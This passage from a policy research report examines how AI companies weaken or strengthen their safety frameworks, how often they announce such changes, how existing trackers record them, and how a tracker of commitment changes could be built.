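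On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears. Companies said nothing about 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings, an odds ratio of 1.15. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in four (p = 0.74). Most of the gap therefore comes from partial announcements, which mention the subject without making clear that the company has loosened or tightened the rule. These account for 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings.

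Much of the strict gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its two revisions but none of the 23 weakenings. If DeepMind is excluded, 65 per cent of weakenings and 59 per cent of strengthenings in Zhu's figures were not fully announced. Excluding Anthropic instead widens the gap, to 79 against 48 per cent. The gap evidently varies a great deal between companies.

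Zhu reports that the strict gap is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test wrongly treats changes within one revision as independent. The higher strict rate for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions is more reassuring, although some of those comparisons are weak evidence. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite the rates were 77 and 75 per cent.

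### Whether lists and redlines help

Some companies describe a revision in prose, while others list the changes. The strict rate was 70 per cent for the three prose accounts and 61 per cent for the five lists. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Zhu compared every possible set of three revisions with the other five. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13 per cent of the 56 comparisons, so the study can't establish that lists are better.

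Zhu also found that the strict rate tended to be lower when a company listed more items, with a correlation of −0.58. In Zhu's example, Microsoft published six items for 21 changes and had a rate of 86 per cent, while OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and had a rate of 57 per cent. But both companies published two items for every seven changes, so their rates should have been similar if the number of items explained how much a company disclosed. Across all eight revisions, the correlation between the strict rate and the number of items per change is only −0.13. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

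The evidence for redlines comes from one small revision, Anthropic's update of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, and the redline marked all five. Anthropic also described the revision on its website and in the policy's changelog. In those two accounts, it fully announced three of the changes, partly announced one and omitted one.

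The partly announced change concerned internal criticism of Risk Reports. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "separate internal reviewers" had to provide this criticism, but in version 3.1 the company only promises to solicit internal feedback. In the changelog for version 3.1, Anthropic mentions a change to how it uses this feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer have to be separate. The omitted change affects which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Anthropic used to compare an internal model's risks with those of its public models, and now compares them with those of any model in an earlier Risk Report. An internal model could therefore be left out of a Risk Report because an earlier internal model was just as risky. Anthropic called the revision "mostly clarificatory", whereas Zhu classed four of the five changes as weakenings.

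A redline marks changes without an explanation. Six of the 15 passages marked in this one were editorial, and nothing in it indicated the direction of the two changes that the other accounts had missed. A reader could sort through 15 passages in an hour, but a redline of a complete rewrite would mark most of the document. Zhu also did not trace the other four redlined revisions, so their zero rates are assumptions.

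Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. In that version, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous text in its changelog, but the entry is two sentences long. It describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which explains Anthropic's reasons at length but does not list the changes. Zhu says that Anthropic has redlined five of its seven revisions, but Anthropic's list of versions shows eight.

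### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with help from Anthropic's Claude on the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Accepting them on that basis was too optimistic. When Zhu had Claude repeat the coding of all the entries three times, at least one run differed from the existing codes on 249 entries. Zhu re-examined all 249, had fresh copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements.

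In the re-examination, Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how precisely an account must identify a group of commitments before a change counts as partly announced.

Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries as a check. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its direction (0.92 for both). On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced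 or partly announced, which determines the strict rate. The models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent for the sample, and Zhu's gave 58. With a different coder, the headline figure would probably change by several points but not fall drastically.

Agreement among AI coders is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently, because the models may make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having AI judges choose the better of two responses. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula:

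Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the main panel of ten, ρ was 0.206, which gives 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated (ρ = 0.56), so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

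Judging responses differs from coding policies, so these numbers don't apply directly to Zhu's study. But its coders had even more in common, since all were Claude models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Using another company's model might help less than expected, because Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between providers as within one. It would still remove the concern that Claude might judge its own developer's accounts too kindly or too harshly, which matters because Anthropic's revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes.

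Small coding errors can also change the result of a statistical test. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used AI models to repeat 37 text-coding tasks from published social science. Even the best models they tested led to wrong conclusions on about 31 per cent of hypotheses, most often when the p-value was near 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. Zhu used newer models, which probably make fewer errors, but one of Zhu's results still lost significance after the re-examination. The p-value for the simplest test of prose accounts against lists rose from 0.041 to 0.10. The strict gap between weakenings and strengthenings remained, although it shrank from 25 points to 18.

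Human coders could settle much of this, and Zhu has published the materials they would need, but the coders might not agree with one another either. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023), reviewers compared the registered plans of medical trials with the published results. Before discussing their disagreements, they scored only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement.

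### What counts as one change

The rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides a policy. Suppose a company clearly announces two changes and adds that it has "revised the section on testing", where six commitments changed. If the researcher counts each commitment separately, six of the eight changes are only partly announced, and the strict rate is 75 per cent. If the researcher counts the testing section as one change, the strict rate is about 33 per cent.

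Zhu tested this by grouping the changes into 170 sections. Counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it lowered the strict rate to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Counting a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent gave a strict rate of 58 per cent. Counting individual changes is more useful to someone who cares about a particular promise, such as outside testing, while counting sections better describes what a reader of the whole document would miss.

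These rates count every change equally, however important it is. Anthropic's first revision has one of the lowest lenient rates in the study, with 12 silent changes out of 79, but one of those 12 replaced its original promise to pause. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It could reasonably dispute Zhu's classification of this change as silent, because its policy still contained a narrower duty to pause some training. But if Zhu is right, the most important change in the revision was silent, despite the low rate.

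It is also hard to say whether 64 per cent is unusually high, because nobody has calculated the same rate for another industry. Medical research offers the nearest comparison. Before a trial begins, researchers register the main outcome it will measure, so that they can't later choose whichever result looks best. In a sample of 292 German trials, Holst and colleagues found that 161 had changed a main outcome at some point, and only two of those reported the change in the published article. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found substantive changes to the planned outcomes in 51 of 54 trials. About 90 per cent of those 51 disclosed the changes in neither the registry nor the article.

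AI companies look fairly open by comparison, though the medical studies count whole trials and Zhu counts individual changes. It is also reasonable to expect more of a changelog, whose only purpose is to tell readers what changed, than of a journal article, which exists mainly to report results.

### Why companies leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, an idea Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. The people who write a changelog may likewise know the main aims of a revision without knowing every sentence that changed. This would explain why so many changes were only partly announced, but not why weakenings would be less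 visible than strengthenings.

The second explanation is decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977 and Nils Brunsson developed further. An organisation may present outsiders with a formal image that differs from its practice, so it would publicise the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu thinks the results on direction fit this explanation better, but the support is modest because the gap appears only on the strict reading and varies widely between companies.

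Weakenings might also be less visible for more innocent reasons. Zhu suggests that people writing a changelog may be enthusiastic about their new ideas. The size of a revision could matter too. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite contained 56 weakenings and four strengthenings, and anyone summarising it would have had to group many of the weakenings together. But size can't explain what happened with DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which contained only six weakenings. DeepMind fully announced none of them, but it fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings.

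A silent change is missing from the company's published account, but that does not prove the company tried to hide it. Anthropic keeps its old policies on the same page as the current one, so anyone can compare them and find the changes it did not list. A company may also have explained a change privately to a regulator, which would not lower its rate of silent changes because Zhu counts only published accounts. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence of what the writers knew, such as an earlier draft of the changelog that included a change the company later removed.

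## What existing trackers record and what they miss

Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks ends in July 2026, so it misses anything a company has changed since. Keeping such a record current requires a tracker, in which people watch for changes, classify each one under fixed rules and keep the evidence. Conservationists built one for protected areas more than a decade ago, and several groups now monitor some of what AI companies promise.

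### How PADDDtracker works

PADDDtracker is a civil society project, not a government one. Golden Kroner and colleagues, who compiled the global count of rollbacks, included several researchers from Conservation International, an environmental group. For the United States and the Amazonian countries, they searched legal archives and consulted experts. They added records from 66 other countries. Researchers had searched some of those countries just as thoroughly, but in others they had recorded only cases they came across or that the public reported.

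Each record covers one legal change to one protected area. Under PADDDtracker's definitions, contributors fill in:

- the area's name, country, founding year, and size before and after the change;
- the type of change, and how much land or sea it affects;
- whether a government has enacted the change or only proposed it, and in what year;
- the proximate cause, from a fixed list that includes mining, infrastructure and rural settlements;
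- whether the government later reversed the change, fully or partly, and when;
- whether it protected another area at the same time to compensate;
- whether the same decision affected other protected areas;
- the sources, with quotations where possible and any conflicting accounts.

To record a park's downsizing, a contributor needs a statement that the law reduced the park's area. A smaller area in a newer official list is not enough, because someone may simply have measured the park again. A proposal counts only once a body with authority over the area is formally considering it, so a mining company's demand or a minister's passing remark does not qualify. These rules keep out rumours, but they also exclude pressure that never leads to a formal proposal.

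### Why the counts can mislead

Each record covers one area, so a single decision can produce many records. Of the 269 enacted events in the United States, 186 came from the 2016 rule on plant gathering and 34, or 13 per cent, from industrial development. Without the plant rule, industrial development accounts for 41 per cent of the remaining 83 events. Including the rule therefore makes industrial development look like a much less common reason for American parks to lose protection.

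The problem is worldwide, since 89 per cent of enacted events came from decisions that affected several areas at once. If that share applies to all 3,749 events, governments made at most about 2,080 separate decisions, and possibly far fewer, because each decision that affected several areas produced at least two events. PADDDtracker's field for these decisions records only whether an event was part of a wider change, so a researcher who wants to count decisions has to work out which events came from the same one.

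Measuring area instead of counting events creates the opposite problem. President Trump's cuts to Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante in 2017 were only two events, but they removed 8,145 square kilometres, just over half of all the land that American rollbacks had taken out of protection since 1892. Area is also a poor measure of a downgrade, because a permit to gather plants and a permit to drill for oil can cover the same area. Safety commitments don't cover any land, so a tracker of AI policies can't use even this imperfect measure of importance.

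Differences in law distort comparisons of rollbacks between countries. Rollbacks have affected 85 per cent of Colombia's protected areas and only 5 per cent of Bolivia's, partly because Bolivia had allowed extraction in some areas from the start and so had fewer restrictions to relax. Similarly, a company that has never published a safety framework can't weaken one, so it will look better in a count of weakenings than a company that promised a great deal and withdrew some of it.

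The counts also depend on where people have looked. Systematic searches found that rollbacks had affected 20 per cent of protected areas on land in Australia and 43 per cent of protected areas in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Golden Kroner and colleagues suspected that rollbacks were also widespread in India and Cambodia, where nobody had done a full search, and noted that many countries' legal documents were inaccessible. Some of any increase in the total may therefore be old events that researchers have only just found. PADDDtracker's website gives more than 4,400 enacted events up to 2020, at least 650 more than the count up to 2018, but most of the added events may have happened in 2018 or earlier.

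Probably no one still updates the database regularly. The totals on the website stop at 2020 for enacted events and 2019 for proposals, although a study of Myanmar published in 2025 cites a count that runs to 2021. The home page describes the 2017 cut to Bears Ears as the largest in American history, but doesn't mention that President Biden restored the monument in 2021 or that it was cut again in 2026. Golden Kroner and colleagues had recommended that governments report rollbacks, as they already report new protected areas. In 2019, the official world database of protected areas didn't include rollbacks, so researchers and volunteers had to record them.

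### Watchtower: edits and alleged violations

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes it as a record of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, with a written analysis of each case. Because it includes violations, it can cover cases like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the framework's text did not change.

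In September 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A comparison of texts would also miss this kind of failure. To notice that a document is missing, someone has to keep a list of the documents a company owes.

Another of the group's findings was an edit that is hard to classify. In March 2025 it reported that Anthropic had removed the White House pledges of 2023 from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Under PADDDtracker's rules this would not count as a withdrawal, because nobody with authority had said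 the pledges were over. That standard is too strict for most safety frameworks, but it seems right here because the pledges were a joint text that Anthropic had only reproduced. A tracker could record the deletion and the company's reply without calling it a withdrawal.

Watchtower is more useful for finding individual cases of weakening than for measuring how common they are. The Midas Project, which runs it, is a campaigning organisation that relies heavily on unpaid volunteers and publicly presses companies to correct what it considers backtracking. It has much more reason to investigate a suspicious release than to log small improvements to a policy. Using Watchtower's cases to estimate what share of all changes are weakenings would therefore probably give too high a figure.

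### Lists of commitments and frameworks

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, lists the commitments themselves. Stein-Perlman announced the list in May 2024, asked readers to report missing entries, and wrote, "I intend to keep it up to date." It is unclear whether the list is still being updated. Stelling and colleagues compared their results with AI Lab Watch's scorecard, but the scorecard is separate from the list, so the comparison doesn't show that the list is current.

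A complete list of this kind would be valuable even if it didn't record changes, because it would include the commitments that companies kept. Researchers need those to compare with the weakened ones, just as the Brazilian studies needed the parks that lost no land.

METR's *Published company policies* lists frameworks rather than individual commitments. It includes nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, with links to the earlier ones. Readers can see from the list that a framework was revised and roughly when, but not what changed. The list also follows version numbers, so a revision would be easy to miss if a company replaced the file without changing the number, as Meta did in 2025.

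Compiling a simple list requires judgement. An earlier copy of METR's page named six signatories of the Seoul pledge that had published no safety framework, and dealt separately with two others, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting those two documents would change the number of companies that had kept the pledge. METR says that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it, and it offers to help companies write their policies.

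METR separately compares the frameworks' contents in a report it updates from time to time. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and includes some of their revised policies. Because the report is organised around what the frameworks have in common, it shows the industry at one moment better than it shows how one company's framework changed over three years.

### Scoring the frameworks

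In an assessment at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score.

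One researcher first scored three of the four areas, and another scored the governance criteria. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the group discussed them until few disagreements remained. This helps keep scores comparable across companies but does not show how closely outsiders using the same criteria would agree.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, of the United Arab Emirates, with 24. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was close to meeting. A company that matched the best score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54 per cent, which is a more modest standard for comparison. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Readers can check the published reasoning to see whether this affected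 G42's score, but few people will read it all because it is more than 100,000 words long.

Overall scores are a poor way to detect weakening. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a company that deleted a commitment worth full marks would lose only about 1.5 points, and could recover them by improving four unrelated criteria from 25 to 50 per cent. The scores for individual criteria would show the loss if somebody scored both versions by the same method. But SaferAI's 2024 assessment used all of a company's public documents, and its later one used only the frameworks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The researchers intend to keep the new method fixed.

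A score for a single date leaves out what happened earlier, as xAI's case shows. The company's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. Stelling and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but xAI's score covers only the August text.

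The assessment also covered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. That choice is sensible for judging Anthropic's most detailed plans, but readers can learn little from the score about what California could enforce. And if Anthropic moved a promise from the policy to the framework, the promise would look as if it had been dropped.

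### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition. They relied mainly on public documents and reporting, and also used a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

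The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". The companies' policies support this finding to different degrees. Anthropic withdrew its broad pause commitment, and Meta withdrew its ban on releasing high-risk models. OpenAI loosened its rules but kept a duty to halt at its Critical level. Google DeepMind had less of a commitment to weaken, because its 2024 framework never strictly required a pause. A record of each edit would show these differences, which the phrase "weakened or eliminated" does not.

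Critics can reasonably question the Index's independence. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell. The institute's release on an earlier edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". These views could make the reviewers harsher when they judge whether a safety plan is adequate. This matters less for the finding on pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

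Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because such companies leave many safety controls to their customers. Not responding to the survey may also have lowered some grades. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and the three companies that failed were all among these four. Those three may have the weakest safety practices, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit.

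A company can rise in the Index while weakening an important promise. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition in which the reviewers criticised its retreat on pausing. It may have improved in other areas, or other companies may have become worse. Small movements between editions are also hard to interpret because the indicators change. There were 33 in an edition that Stelling and colleagues describe and 37 in July 2026.

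### Automated collection

These groups can use an existing archive instead of checking every company's website by hand. In March 2026 the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center released Transparency Hub, which holds more than 20,000 privacy policies, terms of service and community guidelines from over 300 companies. Software detects and downloads new versions, and an AI system checks the quality of each copy. Users can search the documents, compare companies, and see how a policy has changed.

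The archive keeps old versions of the documents it covers from being lost. The three types of document that the lab lists don't include safety frameworks, but these should be easier to collect because only about a dozen companies publish them. Deciding what a change means is harder to automate, and Transparency Hub leaves that to its users.

ConductAtlas, a commercial service, says in its *AI governance observatory* that it monitors 59 AI platforms and tracks 9,467 provisions. It also rates the severity of each change it detects, but its ratings seem to serve business customers. In *AI & SaaS intelligence*, it warns of price rises, new usage limits and altered data terms. It gave a "high" rating to a change in xAI's terms of service whose summary begins with the company's new name. A new name could matter to a customer with a contract but has no obvious bearing on catastrophic risk. ConductAtlas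 shows that monitoring thousands of clauses is already possible, but it is unclear whether those it tracks include any from safety frameworks.

### Functions that no tracker performs

Governments' rules have many trackers of their own, which *AI Policy Tracker Tracker* catalogues. It finds that many of them list enacted laws, but coverage of city rules and enforcement is thinner. A list of enacted laws can also miss a rollback. Colorado had an AI law both before and after May 2026, but the second law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

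The table compares the main trackers.

| Tracker | Unit recorded | Frequency | Covers law? | Archive | Coding rules | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADDDtracker | A legal change to one protected area | Website totals end in 2020 | Yes | Sources and quotations in each record | Definitions for every field | Fixed list |
| Watchtower | A policy change or alleged violation | As cases arise | Alleged breaches of it | Analysis of each case | Case-by-case judgement | No fixed list |
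| AI Lab Watch | A commitment | Intended to be continuous | No | List of commitments | None announced | No |
| METR's list | A version of a framework | As companies publish | No | Links to earlier versions | None | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | A framework's score on one criterion | One edition with the current method | No | Quotation for each score | 65 criteria | No |
| AI Safety Index | A company's grade | Periodic | No | Successive editions | 37 indicators | No |
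| Transparency Hub | A version of a document | Automated | No | More than 20,000 documents | None | No |
| ConductAtlas | A change to a provision | Automated | As background for customers | Browsable record | Severity ratings | No |

The trackers' largest omission is a continuous history of each commitment. Zhu traced commitments this way once, for twelve revisions, but none of the AI trackers in the table does so routinely for safety frameworks. So nobody can look up a promise of outside testing, for example, and see every version of it since 2023.

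Nobody tracks legally binding commitments that companies write themselves, either. Under SB 53, Anthropic can change what California requires of it by editing its own framework. A tracker of statutes would miss the edit because the statute stays the same, and a tracker of voluntary policies might miss it too if it covers a different document.

The AI trackers also have no equivalent of PADDDtracker's fields for causes, reversals and compensating protections. Gallagher and other critics argue that commercial pressure explains particular revisions, but nobody consistently records the company's stated reason, the nearest product launch and any later restoration for every change. Without those records, researchers can't repeat for AI the tests that linked rollbacks of park protections to roads and elections. They would also lack records of many proposed changes, because AI companies, unlike legislatures,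 don't have to publish the proposals they reject. Proposals made up most of the events in the American study of elections.

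## How to build a tracker of commitment changes

A tracker that filled these gaps would need two linked tables, one listing every commitment from the day its issuer published it and the other listing every change to those commitments. The first table would include the commitments that never changed, which any comparison needs.

### Scope

The team needs to set a rule for which companies to track before it looks at any company's record. One workable rule is to add a company when it publishes a safety framework, signs the White House or Seoul pledges, or falls under a law that requires a framework, such as SB 53, and to keep it in the tracker even if it later withdraws all its commitments. The tracker would list a signatory that never published a framework with only its pledge, so that readers don't mistake a lack of other commitments for a clean record.

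For governments, the tracker would cover any statute, regulation or executive order that requires AI developers or sellers to test, limit, secure or report on their systems. It would also cover the mandates of public bodies that test models. The European Union, Britain, the American federal government and the four states with relevant laws (California, Colorado, Illinois and New York) would be enough to start with. If the team adds another country later, it should search that country's records back to its first AI law. Otherwise the total number of recorded changes will rise because people have searched harder, as it did for protected areas.

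The team can use Zhu's test to identify commitments in each company document. The company must be the subject of the sentence and must either promise something or describe a standing practice, as in "we test every model." Conditional promises count, but definitions, descriptions of risk, other people's duties and reports of past tests do not.

Zhu leaves out reports on individual models, as do Stelling and colleagues, because such reports describe what a company did at one moment. A tracker should still include passages from them that change how readers should understand the framework, such as OpenAI's note about ambiguity in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Alleged breaches belong in a separate table, since proving a breach takes different evidence.

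### Capturing the documents

Software should download every document daily and compute each one's hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the software would have flagged the file when Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number. It would also raise many false alarms over trivial corrections.

A second hash, computed from the text alone, ignores changes in layout. ConductAtlas already monitors at least one safety framework this way. Its *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* page shows scheduled captures, version numbers and a hash of the extracted text. But a text hash can miss some changes. For example, DeepMind once corrected a link whose destination does not appear in the extracted text. The team should therefore keep both hashes and have a person review any differences.

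Issuers' own version lists are useful for finding gaps but may be incomplete. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four dated versions of its framework but omits two other files that DeepMind issued under the label 2.0.

Because a hash can prove only that nobody has altered a copy since the team made it, the team should also ask an independent archive to save the same page on the same day, as evidence that the company published the document. The Internet Archive supplied fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection, and Zhu could not obtain three known versions from anyone. Specialist archives can provide another check. For example, AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* includes a summary, dates and a link to the official source.

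A tracker should also save companies' accounts of their revisions, because companies edit those too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework on 22 September 2025. The following April, the company added a passage about version 3.1 to the same page. Anyone who first saved the page after that would have to work out which sentences were there in September.

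Laws are easier to capture because official gazettes, such as the Federal Register and the Official Journal of the European Union, publish dated texts and keep them. The team would still have to copy agency guidance and policy statements, which often appear only on a department's website.

### Splitting and matching commitments

The team also needs a rule for how finely to divide a document, because this affects every later count. A good rule is to separate any two duties that the issuer could change independently. For example, a single sentence in version 3.0 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal review before external deployments and before "large scale internal deployments" of models that reach the research thresholds. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the internal part of the requirement covers "high-risk internal deployments" instead, which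 could add small but dangerous uses and exclude large but harmless ones. Splitting the sentence into two commitments lets the team show that only the internal rule changed and the external one still applies, whereas a single entry would make the whole rule appear to have changed.

Each commitment then needs a permanent identifier. Zhu renumbers commitments for each pair of versions, which works for comparing two texts but makes it laborious to follow one commitment through five versions. Coders can match commitments by subject, as Zhu did. Before recording a commitment as withdrawn, they should search the issuer's other documents, including any compliance framework.

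Companies sometimes delete a commitment because they have fulfilled it. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic removed a goal about internal red-teaming from its roadmap because it had finished the work thirteen days earlier. Anthropic explains this in its archive of former goals, but software comparing two copies of the roadmap would show only that the goal had disappeared.

Language models can do much of the searching. They can list candidate commitments, propose matches and check that each quotation appears in the document. Zhu ran 2,130 such checks. They can confirm that the quoted words are in the document, but not that anyone has interpreted them correctly.

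People should check every apparent removal. Zhu first coded three commitments as removed: OpenAI's promise of outside access, Naver's schedule for evaluations and Anthropic's rule on when to run a full round of tests. On re-examination, Zhu found a weaker counterpart for each. Anthropic's promise of security audits also seemed to have been removed until Zhu found it in another document. Falsely reporting that a company has abandoned a promise is probably the most damaging mistake a tracker could make, and it is easy to make when the new passage uses different words.

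### Coding each change

For every material change, coders answer five questions:

- **What type of change is it?** The issuer may have relaxed, narrowed, withdrawn, postponed, moved, reinterpreted, strengthened or added a commitment.
- **In which direction does it go?** Mixed changes, which Zhu counts as weakenings, made up 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments. A tracker can record both directions and let readers decide how to count them.
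- **What did the issuer alter?** The options are the six that Zhu uses to decide whether a change is material, with the start date added for laws.
- **Did the issuer announce it?** The answer is yes, partly or no, judged only from the revision account.
- **How severe is it?** A low grade covers changes to paperwork and routine procedure. A medium grade means that a safeguard applies later in a model's development, less strictly or to fewer models. A high grade means that the issuer has ended a safeguard or a duty to stop, or suspended it for a year or more.

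Severity grades require judgement, and coders should compare them only within one kind of harm. A year's delay to a rule on hiring software and a year's delay to a rule on biological weapons may receive the same grade without being equally dangerous.

Language models can also suggest codes, but a model can code consistently and still differ from a human coder. In Zhu's study, three runs of the same model agreed closely on whether changes were announced (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86). They agreed much less well with Zhu's codes at the time (about 0.7), because the model used "partly announced" far more often. Running a model several times is a good way to find entries to recheck, but people should still decide whether a change is material, whether the issuer announced it, how severe it is and why it happened.

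### Recording status

A change can be proposed, adopted, brought into force and reversed, all on different dates. PADDDtracker treats a proposal as reversed if the authorities vote against it, withdraw it, cancel it or let it expire. This rule is worth copying because failed proposals are evidence of pressure to weaken commitments. Le Velly and colleagues counted a proposal and its later enactment as two separate events. A tracker could avoid counting the same change twice by keeping a single record with several dates.

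PADDDtracker also records offsets, but only when a government protects other land explicitly to compensate for the loss. The same standard would work for an AI tracker. Without it, coders would have to decide which of a company's new promises make up for which old ones, and a generous coder could find an offset for almost any loss.

Commitments themselves need two further statuses: "fulfilled", for cases such as Anthropic's red-teaming goal, and "expired", for promises with a built-in end, such as the White House pledges.

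### Grading the evidence for causes

The issuer's stated reason and the proximate cause belong in separate fields, since they may differ. For the proximate cause, coders choose from a fixed list: a product launch, competition, cost, alignment with a law, new evidence about risk, a safeguard that proved impractical, a change of government, the correction of an error, or unknown. They then grade the evidence:

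- **A:** internal documents from the time, sworn testimony or an official finding
- **B:** the issuer's specific reason for this change, or a named insider's account
- **C:** a general reason given for the whole revision, or an outsider's argument from several facts
- **D:** timing alone

Microsoft said it made its reviews less frequent to align them with regulation, and that explanation would get a B. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would get a D as evidence of commercial pressure. Coders should record conflicting explanations side by side, as PADDDtracker's contributors do, rather than choose the most plausible one.

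### Checking the codes

Two people should code every material change without seeing each other's answers, and the team should publish how well they agreed. Krippendorff's alpha corrects the raw percentage for matches that would happen by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify ten changes as announced or silent. They both choose "silent" for six and "announced" for two, and they disagree about the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their twenty answers, fourteen are "silent" and six are "announced". The chance that two of those answers drawn at random would differ is 2 × (14 ÷ 20) × (6 ÷ 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55. This is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, even though the coders agreed on 80 per cent of the changes.

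Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. When Zhu had new copies of a model recode the disputed entries, they matched the existing codes on 93 per cent of decisions about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43. Almost all the entries were material, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. The team should publish both the percentage agreement and alpha.

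Before publishing a record, the team should send it to the issuer and allow, say, ten working days for a reply. The issuer may know of a document the coders missed, or may confirm that it still intends to keep a promise it has deleted. The team should publish the reply beside the record, but the issuer should have no veto. The record should also show any later corrections, with the date, the old code and the reason. Zhu has promised a public file of this kind, and recalculates the study's figures whenever an entry changes.

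### Two complete records

The table shows sample records for two changes. DeepMind removed "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the EU postponed its duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. The reply field is empty because nobody has yet sent either record to its issuer for comment.

| Field | DeepMind's research threshold | EU start date for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
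| Document | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI Act, amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| Old text | Covers a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Duties begin on 2 August 2026 |
| New text | Covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
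| Same decision | 31 other material changes | Delay for AI built into products; looser rules for machinery; new bans |
| Type | Narrowed | Postponed by 16 months |
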